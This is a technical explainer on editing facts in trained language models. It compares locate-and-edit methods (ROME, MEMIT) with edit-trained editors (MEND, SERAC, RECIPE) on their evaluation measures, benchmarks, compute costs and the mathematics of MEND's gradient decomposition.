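# Model editors that need edit training: MEND, SERAC, RECIPE and their limits of scale and reliability

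## Changing a fact in a trained model: the task, the measures and the kinds of editor

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes what a trained language model answers about a particular fact without retraining the model or disturbing its other answers. The base model is the model being changed. An edit is a requested change, usually a question with its new answer, and an editor is the method or trained component that carries it out. Researchers began treating model editing as a separate problem around 2020 because facts go out of date much faster than anyone can afford to retrain a large model. Some editors, such as ROME and MEMIT, compute each change from a formula. Others, including MEND, SERAC and RECIPE, first need training on example edits. Both kinds have the same task and undergo much the same tests.

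Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister* (2026). A model whose training text stops before that date will still answer "Keir Starmer" when asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" An edit to correct this pairs the question with the answer "Andy Burnham", but a good edit has to make the model answer more than that one question correctly.

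| Question | Relation to the edit | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | The edited question | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| Who is the UK PM? | A rephrasing | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister. | An entailed question | True | False |
| Who was the UK prime minister in 2025? | A near miss | Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer |
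| What is the capital of Namibia? | An unrelated question | Windhoek | Windhoek |

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used the same question earlier, with Theresa May as the outdated answer and Boris Johnson as the new one.

### Why there is no entry to overwrite

Updating the prime minister's name in a database can mean changing a single cell, but a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, has no equivalent cell. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) explains that each fact depends on many weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that each weight affects many facts. One could correct the training text and train again, but somebody would have to find every passage that reflects the old fact and pay for the training run. Even then, the retrained model should answer questions about the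 changed facts only about as accurately as it answers other questions, which may not be very accurately.

A low-compute alternative is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on the new fact alone. For an edited question $x_e$ and new answer $y_e$, fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ in small steps to lower the loss $-\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$ until the model gives the new answer. This loss has no term for rephrasings such as "Who is the UK PM?" or for unrelated facts such as the capital of Namibia. A model can therefore satisfy it perfectly by answering "Andy Burnham" only to the exact wording of $x_e$, or by answering "Andy Burnham" to every question.

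Both failures occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned single layers of BERT-Base, a small language model, on 32 changed facts. Accuracy on the changed facts reached 66–75%, depending on the layer, while accuracy on all the other facts fell from 28.85% to below 1%. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) found the opposite problem with a BERT model that labels claims true or false. Fine-tuning its first layer made every edit succeed and left over 99% of other predictions unchanged, but only 42% of rephrased claims got the new label. When they fine-tuned all the layers, 96% of rephrased claims got the new label, but 13% of other predictions changed. Fine-tuning all the layers of a question-answering model changed about a third of its other predictions.

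One remedy is to keep the new weights close to the old ones. Zhu and colleagues capped how far any weight could move, which raised accuracy on the other facts to about 18% in the BERT-Base experiment, with 71% accuracy on the changed facts. This was a large improvement but still a heavy loss, partly because a model with similar weights can still give different answers. When De Cao and colleagues trained an editor with a penalty on the size of the weight change, the edited fact-checker kept fewer than half of its other predictions. It kept 98% when they constrained the model's outputs instead.

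Fine-tuning does not always damage a model. When Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a few layers of T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, its accuracy on other questions dropped by less than 0.1 percentage points, though the edits still failed on some rephrasings. They suspected that the model had not finished learning its task, so extra training of any kind did little harm.

### Scope and the three measures

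*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes, and the scope of several edits as the union of their separate scopes. In the table above, the scope covers the edited question, the rephrasing and the entailed question. The near miss falls just outside the scope and is hard to handle because it looks so much like the edited question.

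Suppose there are $n$ edits, each with a question $x_i$ and a new answer $y_i$. Write $f_0$ for the base model and $f_e$ for the edited one, $N_i$ for a set of rephrasings of $x_i$, and $U_i$ for a set of questions unrelated to it. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f_e(x_i) = y_i]$$

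$$\text{generality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{x \in N_i} \mathbb{1}[f_e(x) = y_i]$$

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|U_i|}\sum_{x \in U_i} \mathbb{1}[f_e(x) = f_0(x)]$$

Locality compares the edited model's answers with the base model's, not with the correct answers. If the base model wrongly gives Namibia's capital as "Namibia", an edit with perfect locality leaves that mistake in place.

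These measures can leave two rows of the table untested. Generality covers only rephrasings, so an editor can score 100% on it while the model still marks "Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister" as true. The model's use of an edited fact in answers that follow from it is called propagation and needs separate tests. If $U_i$ contains only questions drawn at random, almost none of them will be near misses. Such questions would not reveal the damage reported in Mitchell and colleagues' 2021 paper, where, after an edit to the president of Mexico, the model also named the new president as vice president.

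Early papers often report a different pair of numbers, edit success and drawdown. The 2021 paper defines edit success as the edited model's average accuracy on the edited question and its rephrasings pooled together:

$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,N(x_e,y_e)\,\cup\,\{(x_e,y_e)\}}\;\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_{y'} p_{\theta_e}(y' \mid x) = y\big]$$

Here $N(x_e,y_e)$ is the set of rephrasings with their answers, and $\theta_e$ is the edited weights. Pooling combines reliability and generality into one figure, so a low score could come from a failure of either. In the 2022 paper, the average covers in-scope inputs, which in its harder test include questions whose answers follow from the edit.

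The two papers define drawdown differently. In the 2021 paper it is the loss of performance on other inputs, measured as a fall in accuracy or, for models that generate free text, a rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. In the 2022 paper's question-answering tests it is the share of out-of-scope questions whose answer changed, which is one minus locality on those questions. For example, if a base model answers 25 of 100 unrelated questions correctly and an edit swaps 40 of its wrong answers for other wrong answers, drawdown is zero by the accuracy definition and 0.40 by the changed-answer definition. The 2022 paper notes that its drawdown figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

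The names of these measures also vary. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* that reliability is often called "efficacy", locality "specificity" and generality "paraphrase".

### One edit, a batch or a sequence

In single editing, the editor makes one change to the base model, the tester scores the result, and the next edit starts again from a fresh copy. Batch editing applies many edits at once to the unedited model. Sequential editing applies them one after another, singly or in batches, each to the model that the last one left. Mazzia and colleagues write the sequential case as

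$$f_t = \mathrm{KE}(f_{t-1}, B_t),$$

where KE is the editor and $B_t$ the batch of edits at step $t$. A single edit is the case of one step and a batch of one.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. In a batch, weight changes that would each work alone alter the same weights and interfere with each other. Editable Neural Networks, an early method, retrains the base model so that a few ordinary gradient steps will edit it well. When Mitchell and colleagues tested it in 2021 on a small question-answering model, its edit success fell from 0.99 for one edit to 0.35 for 25 at once and 0.11 for 125.

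Making edits one after another causes different problems. After the first edit, the editor no longer starts from the model it was designed or trained for, and later edits can erase earlier ones unless the method protects them. Small amounts of damage to other answers can also add up, even if each edit looks harmless when the model is compared with the version just before it.

The score for a sequence of edits also depends on when each edit is tested. One can check whether $f_t(x_t) = y_t$ immediately after each edit, or check whether $f_T(x_t) = y_t$ after all $T$ edits. Immediate scoring can overstate an editor's success, because an edit that makes the model answer "Burnham" at step 1 still gets full marks if the model no longer gives that answer by step 50. Mazzia and colleagues therefore list separate "retain" rates, which use the final model.

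An editor that keeps its edits in a list outside the weights gives the same result whether the edits arrive in a batch or in sequence, because adding a hundred entries one by one produces the same list as adding them together. Mitchell and colleagues note that SERAC was the only editor they compared that guaranteed this.

### The two standard test sets

ZsRE was originally a dataset for extracting facts from text by asking questions about them. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, using crowd workers to write question wordings for each type of fact. De Cao and colleagues turned the data into an editing test because it came with these human-written rephrasings. For the new answers, they used runners-up from the base model's own list of candidate answers. The edits are therefore easier than they look, since the model already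 rated the new answers as fairly likely.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a deliberately harder test with 21,919 records. Each record specifies a false statement to edit into the model, one to which the model initially assigns a low probability. For example, one record changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender. It includes rephrased prompts about Snow and "neighbourhood" prompts about other linebackers, whose positions should not change.

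Testing these neighbours reveals damage that ZsRE misses. On ZsRE, Meng and colleagues measured specificity as accuracy on one random unrelated fact. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2%, and after edits by seven editors the score stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%, so plain fine-tuning looked nearly harmless. On CounterFact, fine-tuning the same model cut the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%, and the larger GPT-J, once fine-tuned, got nearly 90% of neighbourhood prompts wrong.

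CounterFact also has a more lenient test of success than ZsRE. An edit succeeds on CounterFact if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would produce some third answer. ZsRE requires the new answer to be the most probable, so success rates on the two tests are not directly comparable.

### Locate-and-edit: ROME and MEMIT

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) comes from the same 2022 paper as CounterFact. A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector. Each layer adds to that vector the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. In ROME, Meng and colleagues treat the second of the MLP's two weight matrices, $W$, as a store of key–value pairs. The first half of the MLP produces a key $k$ that identifies a subject such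 as "the UK", and multiplying $k$ by $W$ returns a value $v \approx Wk$ that carries what the model has stored about that subject.

Causal tracing finds which layers matter for recalling a fact by running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first, clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the experimenter records every internal vector. In the second, random noise added to the subject's tokens makes the right answer less likely. The third run repeats the corruption but restores one vector from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector matters for recalling the fact. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one middle-layer vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that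 token, the contribution from the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points and the contribution from attention at 1.6.

ROME then edits one middle-layer MLP in three steps.

1. It computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the key at the subject's last token over a set of short random lead-ins.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer when substituted for the MLP's output. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The UK is a…", because the value has to go on carrying everything else about the subject.
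3. It changes $W$ so that the new key returns the new value, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible in the least-squares sense.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

$C$ summarises which keys usually occur, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Multiplying it by any other key $k$ gives the old result plus $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^{T}C^{-1}k$, which is small for keys unlike $k_*$. The edit is called "rank one" because the added matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on the edited statements, 96.4% on rephrasings and 75.4% on neighbours, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. However, each edit stores the association in only one direction. If an edit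 makes "The prime minister of the UK is" end in "Andy Burnham", then "Andy Burnham is the prime minister of" still needs a separate edit.

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, swaps the exact constraint for a compromise among many facts. It looks for the matrix that minimises the total squared error over the old pairs and all the new ones together. Stack the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the new values as columns of $M_1$, and the change to the original matrix $W_0$ is

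$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1.$$

$R$ is the difference between the new values and what the old weights produce. $C_0$ represents the old keys, multiplied by a constant that the user sets. A larger constant protects old answers better but weakens the new ones.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first finds the vector that layer 8 should produce. Working up from layer 3, it divides the remaining change equally among the layers still to be edited, so layer 3 supplies a sixth, layer 4 a fifth of the remainder, and layer 8 all that is left. It recomputes the vectors after editing each layer because the edit alters the vectors in the layers above. When ROME was applied to GPT-J one edit after another, it held up through ten edits but was degrading by 32, while MEMIT made 10,000 edits at once with 98.9%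 success on the edited statements. Those 10,000 edits formed a single batch, so the result doesn't show how a model would perform after thousands of successive edits.

The "locate" half of the name has less support than the algebra. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results in GPT-J with the success of edits to CounterFact facts and found essentially no correlation, so tracing a fact to a layer does not seem to be a good way to choose which layer to edit. The choice of layer still matters, since the MEMIT paper had reported that edits worked considerably worse in late layers, where tracing finds little effect.

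### Editors that learn from example edits

ROME and MEMIT need a sample of ordinary text for their key statistics, but no example edits. Other editors need edit training, in which they first learn from example edits. KnowledgeEditor (De Cao and colleagues) and MEND (Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) are hypernetworks, networks that output changes to another network's weights. SERAC leaves the base model's weights unchanged and stores the edits separately. It uses a trained classifier to make the scope decision, which is whether a stored edit applies to a given query. RECIPE converts each edit into a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the query's words when the edit is relevant.

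## What edit training is and what it costs

In edit training, an editor learns from example edits before it makes real ones. This requires an edit training set, an objective that scores the result of each example edit, and editor parameters that training adjusts to improve the score. After training, the editor uses the same parameters for every real edit.

In MEND, a typical case, each training example contains an edit $(x_e, y_e)$, a rephrasing with its answer $(x'_e, y'_e)$ and an unrelated question $x_{\text{loc}}$. In one example from the 2021 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, the edit places Mount Andrews in South America, the rephrasing is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?", and the unrelated question is about Dennis Rickman, a character in the soap opera *EastEnders*. The new answers don't have to be true. An example that changed Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley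 to Addis Ababa would still teach the editor how to change a birthplace.

Write $\theta$ for the base model's weights, $\phi$ for the editor's parameters and $\theta_\phi$ for the weights after the edit. Training looks for the $\phi$ that gives the lowest average, over the whole edit training set, of

$$-c\,\log p_{\theta_\phi}(y'_e \mid x'_e) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_\phi}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

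The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer to the rephrasing. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. It is small when the edit barely changes the model's response to the unrelated question. The constant $c$, which was 0.1 in all of MEND's experiments, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Ordinary fine-tuning on an edit has neither term. Mitchell and colleagues tried adding the second term at edit time on GPT-J, which required access to the training data for every edit. Edit success fell from 0.80 to 0.36, while damage to other text decreased only slightly. MEND used both terms during training and afterwards needed only the edit itself. Its edit success was 0.88.

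An editor trained this way can learn only the distinctions present in its examples. MEND's unrelated questions were chosen at random, so few of them resembled the edited question. After an edit naming Opel as the maker of the Astra, a T5 model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. For SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues added unrelated questions that closely resembled the edited one. They also trained two parts with separate objectives: a classifier that accepts questions the edit covers and rejects others, and a small model that gives the new answers. Neither loss includes the base model, but this is still edit training because both parts learn from example edits and apply what they learn to later edits.

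### The first trained editors

Mazzia and colleagues trace model editing as a task to Editable Neural Networks, which Sinitsin and colleagues introduced in 2020. This method retrains the base model to make it easy to edit, so the learned parameters are the model's own weights. If $\theta'$ stands for the weights after a gradient step on an edit, the loss is

$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}}(\theta') + c_{\text{loc}}\,L_{\text{loc}}(\theta, \theta').$$

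The first term keeps the model good at its original task, the second rewards the new answer, and the third penalises changes to unrelated answers. The idea comes from MAML, a meta-learning method for finding starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few gradient steps.

This method worked well on small models. When Mitchell and colleagues reimplemented it, it roughly matched MEND on single edits to a fact-checker and a question-answering model, and it scored 0.93 to MEND's 0.86 on a text-generation task. They could not run it on models of 2.7 billion parameters or more because training needed too much memory. Training has to differentiate through the gradient step, compute gradients for the entire model even when the edits touch only its last layers, and hold a second copy of the original model. The extra training can also alter the model's answers before anyone has made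 an edit. Comparing the model with the original copy during training helps limit this drift but cannot rule it out.

KnowledgeEditor followed in 2021 and moved the learned parameters into a separate network. That network reads the question, the old answer and the new answer. For each weight matrix $W$ that it edits, it outputs a mask $m$, an offset $b$ and a scale $\alpha$, which turn the fine-tuning gradient $\nabla_W$ into a change:

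$$W' = W - \alpha\,(m \odot \nabla_W) + b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. A full mask and offset would mean two output numbers for every weight, so KnowledgeEditor restricts both to rank-one matrices. The base model stays exactly as it was until an edit arrives, and training fits on one GPU.

KnowledgeEditor also did well on the small fact-checker and question-answering model, with success rates of 0.95 and 0.98, but on four models of 2.7 to 11 billion parameters its success rate was between 0.00 and 0.04. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that mapping the words of an edit directly to weight changes is too hard, and that rank-one outputs carry too little information for long answers. The second explanation can't fully account for the failures, because edits also failed on the two large models that were answering short factual questions. MEND kept the separate network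 but used the gradient as its input instead of the text.

### Border cases

Many editors need some preparation, but not all of it is edit training. For example, MEMIT computes its key statistics for GPT-J from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, without scoring the result of any edit. MEMIT also runs 25 steps of gradient descent for each fact, but it uses the result only for that fact and starts over for the next one.

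The closest MEMIT comes to edit training is in choosing the constant that weighs old associations against new ones. Meng and colleagues tried a range of values on test edits and found the best overall score at around 10,000; their setting for GPT-J was 15,000. Picking a parameter this way is better called tuning, because counting it as edit training would include nearly every method with an adjustable setting. Even the fine-tuning baseline in the same paper would qualify, since they tuned its penalty on 10,000 edits.

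An editor can keep edits outside the weights without edit training. GRACE stores each edit in a kind of dictionary and uses the distance between internal vectors to determine whether it applies. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RECIPE, leaves GRACE off its list of methods that need edit training.

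Mitchell and colleagues also tested a cache that needs no training. It saves an internal vector for each edited question and returns the saved answer to any query within a set distance. On ordinary zsRE rephrasings it matched MEND, with edit success above 0.99 against MEND's 0.98. On a harder version of zsRE its edit success was 0.32 against MEND's 0.66, and it failed almost completely at continuing passages of text. Halving the distance cut success on zsRE to 0.70, and doubling it lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by 22 percentage points.

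LTE (Learning to Edit) fine-tunes the base model to follow an edit placed as text before the query, and finds the relevant edit with an off-the-shelf retriever. This is edit training even though it adjusts the base model's own parameters, as Editable Neural Networks also does. R-ROME adds a retrieval model to ROME. Chen and colleagues don't list it among the methods that need edit training, but they trained it on the same data as RECIPE. By the definition above, only its retriever has had edit training, not its formula for changing weights.

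*MetaKE* is the most confusing case because its full title includes "meta-learning". *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) keeps the two steps of a locate-and-edit method, finding a target vector and then computing a weight change, but lets the second step inform the first. In each of 15 rounds, it computes a provisional weight change, measures an edit loss and a locality loss on the resulting model, and adjusts the target vector.

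Those losses look much like MEND's, but MetaKE applies them only to the current edit. The next request starts from a new target vector, and MetaKE has no prior edit training set and no editor parameters that carry over between edits. So it isn't edit training, though it does some of the work at edit time that MEND does in advance. When Liu and colleagues removed this refinement on LLaMA3, success on zsRE rephrasings fell from 92.45% to 88.35%.

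### Training, editing and answering

Mazzia and colleagues point out that researchers often ignore efficiency, although it is one of the main reasons to edit a model instead of retraining it. Editing takes time and compute at four stages: training the editor, making each edit, answering each later query, and retraining the editor when the base model changes.

Mitchell and colleagues report that training MEND takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. They capped training at 500,000 steps and stopped earlier if the validation loss went 20,000 steps without improving. Training RECIPE takes about three days on one NVIDIA A800, with up to 150,000 steps and 220 to 250 million trainable parameters. Edit training also requires a supply of examples. The version of zsRE that Chen and colleagues used has 162,555 training examples, while RIPE, a dataset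 about the knock-on effects of edits, has only 3,000.

Two sets of timings show how long edits take, but neither includes edit training. Meng and colleagues timed 10,000 edits to GPT-J on A6000 GPUs. MEND took 98.25 seconds, fine-tuning 1,716 seconds, MEMIT about 26,773 seconds and ROME 44,248 seconds, or more than 12 hours. Chen and colleagues measured eleven editors' average times for a single edit and for a query after 10,000 edits. The editors included WILKE, which chooses a layer to suit each edit, T-Patcher, which adds neurons for each edit, and MALMEN, a successor to MEND designed for large batches.

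| Editor | Edit training? | Seconds per edit (10,000 edits to GPT-J) | Seconds per edit (single edits) | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 0.17 | 1.72 | 0.0589 |
| ROME | No | 4.42 | 17.16 | 0.0586 |
| MEMIT | No | 2.68 | 33.66 | 0.0591 |
| WILKE | No | – | 38.72 | 0.0587 |
| T-Patcher | No | – | 5.91 | 0.0615 |
| GRACE | No | – | 12.53 | 0.0936 |
| R-ROME | Retriever only | – | 17.31 | 0.0606 |
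| MEND | Yes | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.0590 |
| MALMEN | Yes | – | 2.34 | 0.0589 |
| LTE | Yes | – | 0.008 | 0.0634 |
| RECIPE | Yes | – | 0.008 | 0.0598 |

Most of the trained editors are fast because they don't need repeated gradient steps for each edit. MALMEN is the exception, and was slower than plain fine-tuning in this test.

MEMIT is faster than ROME when it makes ten thousand edits in one batch, but about half as fast when it makes them one at a time. The likely reason is that MEMIT has to invert a large matrix for each layer it edits. It does this once for a whole batch, but has to repeat it for every single edit. The batch time could fall a good deal further, since 88% of it was spent finding the target vectors one after another, and Meng and colleagues note that this step could run in parallel.

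Changing weights does not slow queries, because the edited network stays the same size. The five pure weight-editing methods and fine-tuning all take between 0.0586 and 0.0591 seconds per query, a range that roughly indicates the measurement noise. RECIPE is about 2% slower, and LTE is about 8% slower because it puts the text of the edit in front of the query. GRACE is nearly 60% slower because it searches its dictionary for every token it predicts.

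Chen and colleagues add the time for one edit to the time for one query and report that RECIPE has the lowest total. This gives too little weight to queries, because a model in use normally answers many of them for every edit. RECIPE is about 17.16 seconds faster than ROME per edit but 0.0012 seconds slower per query, so, not counting training, it loses its advantage at roughly 14,300 queries per edit. A busy service could easily reach that number. The estimate is crude, though, because the difference in query time is only about twice the noise.

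SERAC is missing from both sets of timings, but Mitchell and colleagues measured its query times after ten edits. On question answering, the unedited model took 87 milliseconds, and SERAC took 92 for questions outside the scope of any edit. Questions covered by an edit took only 31 because a smaller model answers them. Fact-checking needed a slower classifier, and the time rose from 7 to 19 milliseconds. SERAC's extra networks also increase total memory use from 2.96 to 3.47 GB for question answering and from 0.44 to 1.18 GB for fact-checking. Each edit takes up about 3 KB, so 10,000 of them would need around 30 MB.

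### How many edits repay the training

Suppose training takes $T$ seconds, each edit then takes $a$ seconds, and an editor without edit training takes $b$ seconds per edit. The training has repaid its cost after

$$n^* = \frac{T}{b - a}$$

edits. For MEND against ROME, taking the full day as the training time and the GPT-J timings for the edits, this is

$$n^* = \frac{86{,}400}{4.4248 - 0.0098} \approx 19{,}600.$$

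Against MEMIT the figure is about 32,400, and against fine-tuning about 534,000.

These numbers combine different set-ups. The one-day training time is an upper bound from Mitchell and colleagues, who used RTX Titan and A40 GPUs and models of up to 11 billion parameters, while the edit times are for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on A6000s. If training for GPT-J took six hours, MEND's total time, including training, would match ROME's after about 4,900 edits. With a full day of training, the slower single-edit timings from Chen and colleagues would also lower the break-even point, from 19,600 edits to about 5,100.

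But MEND stops working long before that point. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, it had lost all its effect on CounterFact before 1,000 edits. ROME fails early too, so the calculation at 19,600 edits compares the speed of two editors that no longer work. MEMIT is a fairer comparison because it still worked at 10,000 edits, but MEND fails long before it could catch up with MEMIT.

Edit training is easier to justify when the edits go to separate copies of a model. A company might keep thousands of copies of the same base model for different customers and change one fact in each. One trained MEND could edit all of them, and no copy would accumulate enough edits to break it. GPU time also doesn't reflect how quickly an urgent correction can be made. Training can happen before anyone knows which fact will need changing, and the correction then takes a fraction of a second.

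RECIPE takes three days to train, and it saves enough time per edit over ROME to make up for this after about 15,100 edits. Chen and colleagues tested only up to 10,000 edits, but RECIPE still gave the new answer to about 94% of edited zsRE questions at that point, so it has a much better chance than MEND of working long enough to make up its training time.

### When the base model changes

An editor trained with MEND for one base model wouldn't work with the next, so it would have to be retrained. MEND turns a base model's gradients into changes to that model's weights. Another model gives different gradients for the same edit, and if its weight matrices have different dimensions, the old editor can't accept them as input. Retraining also takes more compute as base models grow, because every training step runs the base model. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that a single training run could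 in theory cover several base models, but they didn't try it.

RECIPE does not change the base model's weights, but it is still trained for one particular model. Its soft prompts fit that model's input, and its training uses that model's responses to them. Chen and colleagues trained it separately for GPT2-XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2.

Locate-and-edit methods also need some preparation for each new model. To edit GPT-NeoX after GPT-J, Meng and colleagues collected new statistics, moved to layers 6 to 10 and raised the balancing constant to 20,000. This is less work than edit training, but it can go wrong. Chen and colleagues measured ROME's success on single zsRE edits at 99% on GPT-J and 53% on LLaMA-2. They suspected the cause was LLaMA-2's MLP, which has three weight matrices where GPT-J's has two. AlphaEdit, a later locate-and-edit method, has worked on LLaMA3, which shares that design. Liu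 and colleagues measured its success there at 94% after 2,000 zsRE edits.

A trained SERAC can be used with different base models because it works from the text of the edit and the query, not from the base model's weights, gradients or internal vectors. The only detail of the base model it depends on is how that model splits text into tokens. Mitchell and colleagues trained it once and attached it to T5 models of various sizes. Edit success stayed above 0.99 on ordinary questions and above 0.92 on the harder set.

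The tests covered only the T5 family, but the result depends little on the choice of base model, because SERAC's own small model answers every question that its classifier accepts. For the same reason, upgrading to a much stronger base model will not improve answers to the questions that the edits cover.

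## MEND: learning to turn a gradient into an edit

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) begins an edit the way fine-tuning does. It runs the base model on the edited question, measures the loss on the new answer and computes the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on that loss. MEND then passes the gradient through a small trained network and subtracts the result from the weights in one step, whereas fine-tuning takes many small steps. It decomposes the gradient because a raw gradient is far too large for a small network to process.

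### Factoring the gradient

Take one weight matrix $W$ in one of the base model's MLPs, and a single token. The layer receives an input vector $u$ and outputs $v = Wu$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$. It measures the error in the output, since moving $v$ against $\delta$ lowers the loss. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the $j$th input and affects only the $i$th output, so the chain rule gives

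$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^{T}.$$

This is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector. If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, its gradient has $d^2$ entries, but the $2d$ numbers in $\delta$ and $u$ determine all of them.

In the largest models that Mitchell and colleagues edited in 2021, $d$ was around 10,000. An editor that took all $d^2$ numbers in the gradient as input and produced just two vectors of length $d$ would need $d^2 \times 2d = 2d^3$ parameters, even with a single linear layer. That is two trillion, about 180 times as many as in the 11-billion-parameter model it would edit. Limiting the layer to a low rank $r$ reduces the count to $r(d^2 + 2d)$, which is still about 100 million per unit of rank. A network that takes $u$ and $\delta$ instead has only $2d$, or 20,000, inputs.

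A question and its answer contain many tokens, and each token contributes its own outer product. MEND transforms these products one at a time and adds the results, so the final change to a matrix can have a rank of 10 or even 100, while KnowledgeEditor's outputs are limited to rank one.

### The editor network

For each token and each layer that it edits, MEND does the following.

1. It rescales every entry of $u$ and $\delta$ to have mean zero and variance one over the edit training set. Without this, the entries can differ in size by several orders of magnitude.
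2. It joins the two vectors into one vector $z$ and passes $z$ through two small blocks:

$$h = z + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1z + b) + o_1\big), \qquad g(z) = h + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot U_2V_2h + o_2\big).$$

3. It splits $g(z)$ back into a new input factor $\tilde u$ and a new error factor $\tilde\delta$.
4. It changes the weights to $\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^{T}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size that training sets separately for each layer.

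Here $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $U_1$, $V_1$, $U_2$ and $V_2$ are low-rank factors that replace full matrices. Layers whose weight matrices have the same shape share these factors. Only the scales $s$, the offsets $o$ and the step size $\alpha$ are specific to a layer. A transformer's MLPs have weight matrices of two shapes, so MEND needs two networks regardless of the number of layers.

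Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, rebuilt MEND with factors of rank 1,920. For a 10,000 × 10,000 weight matrix, the four factors would contain about 154 million numbers, which is less than a ten-thousandth of two trillion.

Each block adds a correction to its input. Since $U_1$ and $U_2$ start at zero, the corrections do too, and an untrained MEND returns its rescaled input. Its edits are then close to ordinary fine-tuning steps, so training can improve on a rough edit instead of having to find one from random changes.

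### Training on trial edits

In each training step, MEND makes a trial edit with its current editor network and measures the two terms of its training loss on the edited model, $L_{\text{e}}$ for the rephrasing and $L_{\text{loc}}$ for the unrelated question. It then adjusts the editor network to lower their weighted sum, discards the edited weights and moves on to another example. *PropMEND* (2025), which extends MEND, treats the trial edit as an inner loop and the adjustment of the editor network as an outer loop.

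The edited question appears in neither term, so training does not reward a change that works only with the original wording. In principle, $L_{\text{loc}}$ should compare the probabilities of every possible answer to the unrelated question, but that would take far too long. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues compared the two models' predictions only at the tokens of the correct answer.

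The base model's weights stay fixed while MEND trains, so MEND needs less memory than Editable Neural Networks. But this also means every trial edit starts from the same unedited weights.

### A two-by-two example

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that Edit A has input $u = (1, 2)$ and error $\delta = (0.5, -1)$. The raw gradient is

$$\delta u^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

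Subtracting this matrix, with a step size of 1, changes the output for any input $x$ by $-\delta\,(u \cdot x)$. For Edit A's own input, $u \cdot u = 5$, so the output moves by $(-2.5, 5)$, the direction that lowers the loss. But if an unrelated question produces the input $(0, 1)$, its dot product with $u$ is 2, so its output moves by $(-1, 2)$, 40% as far.

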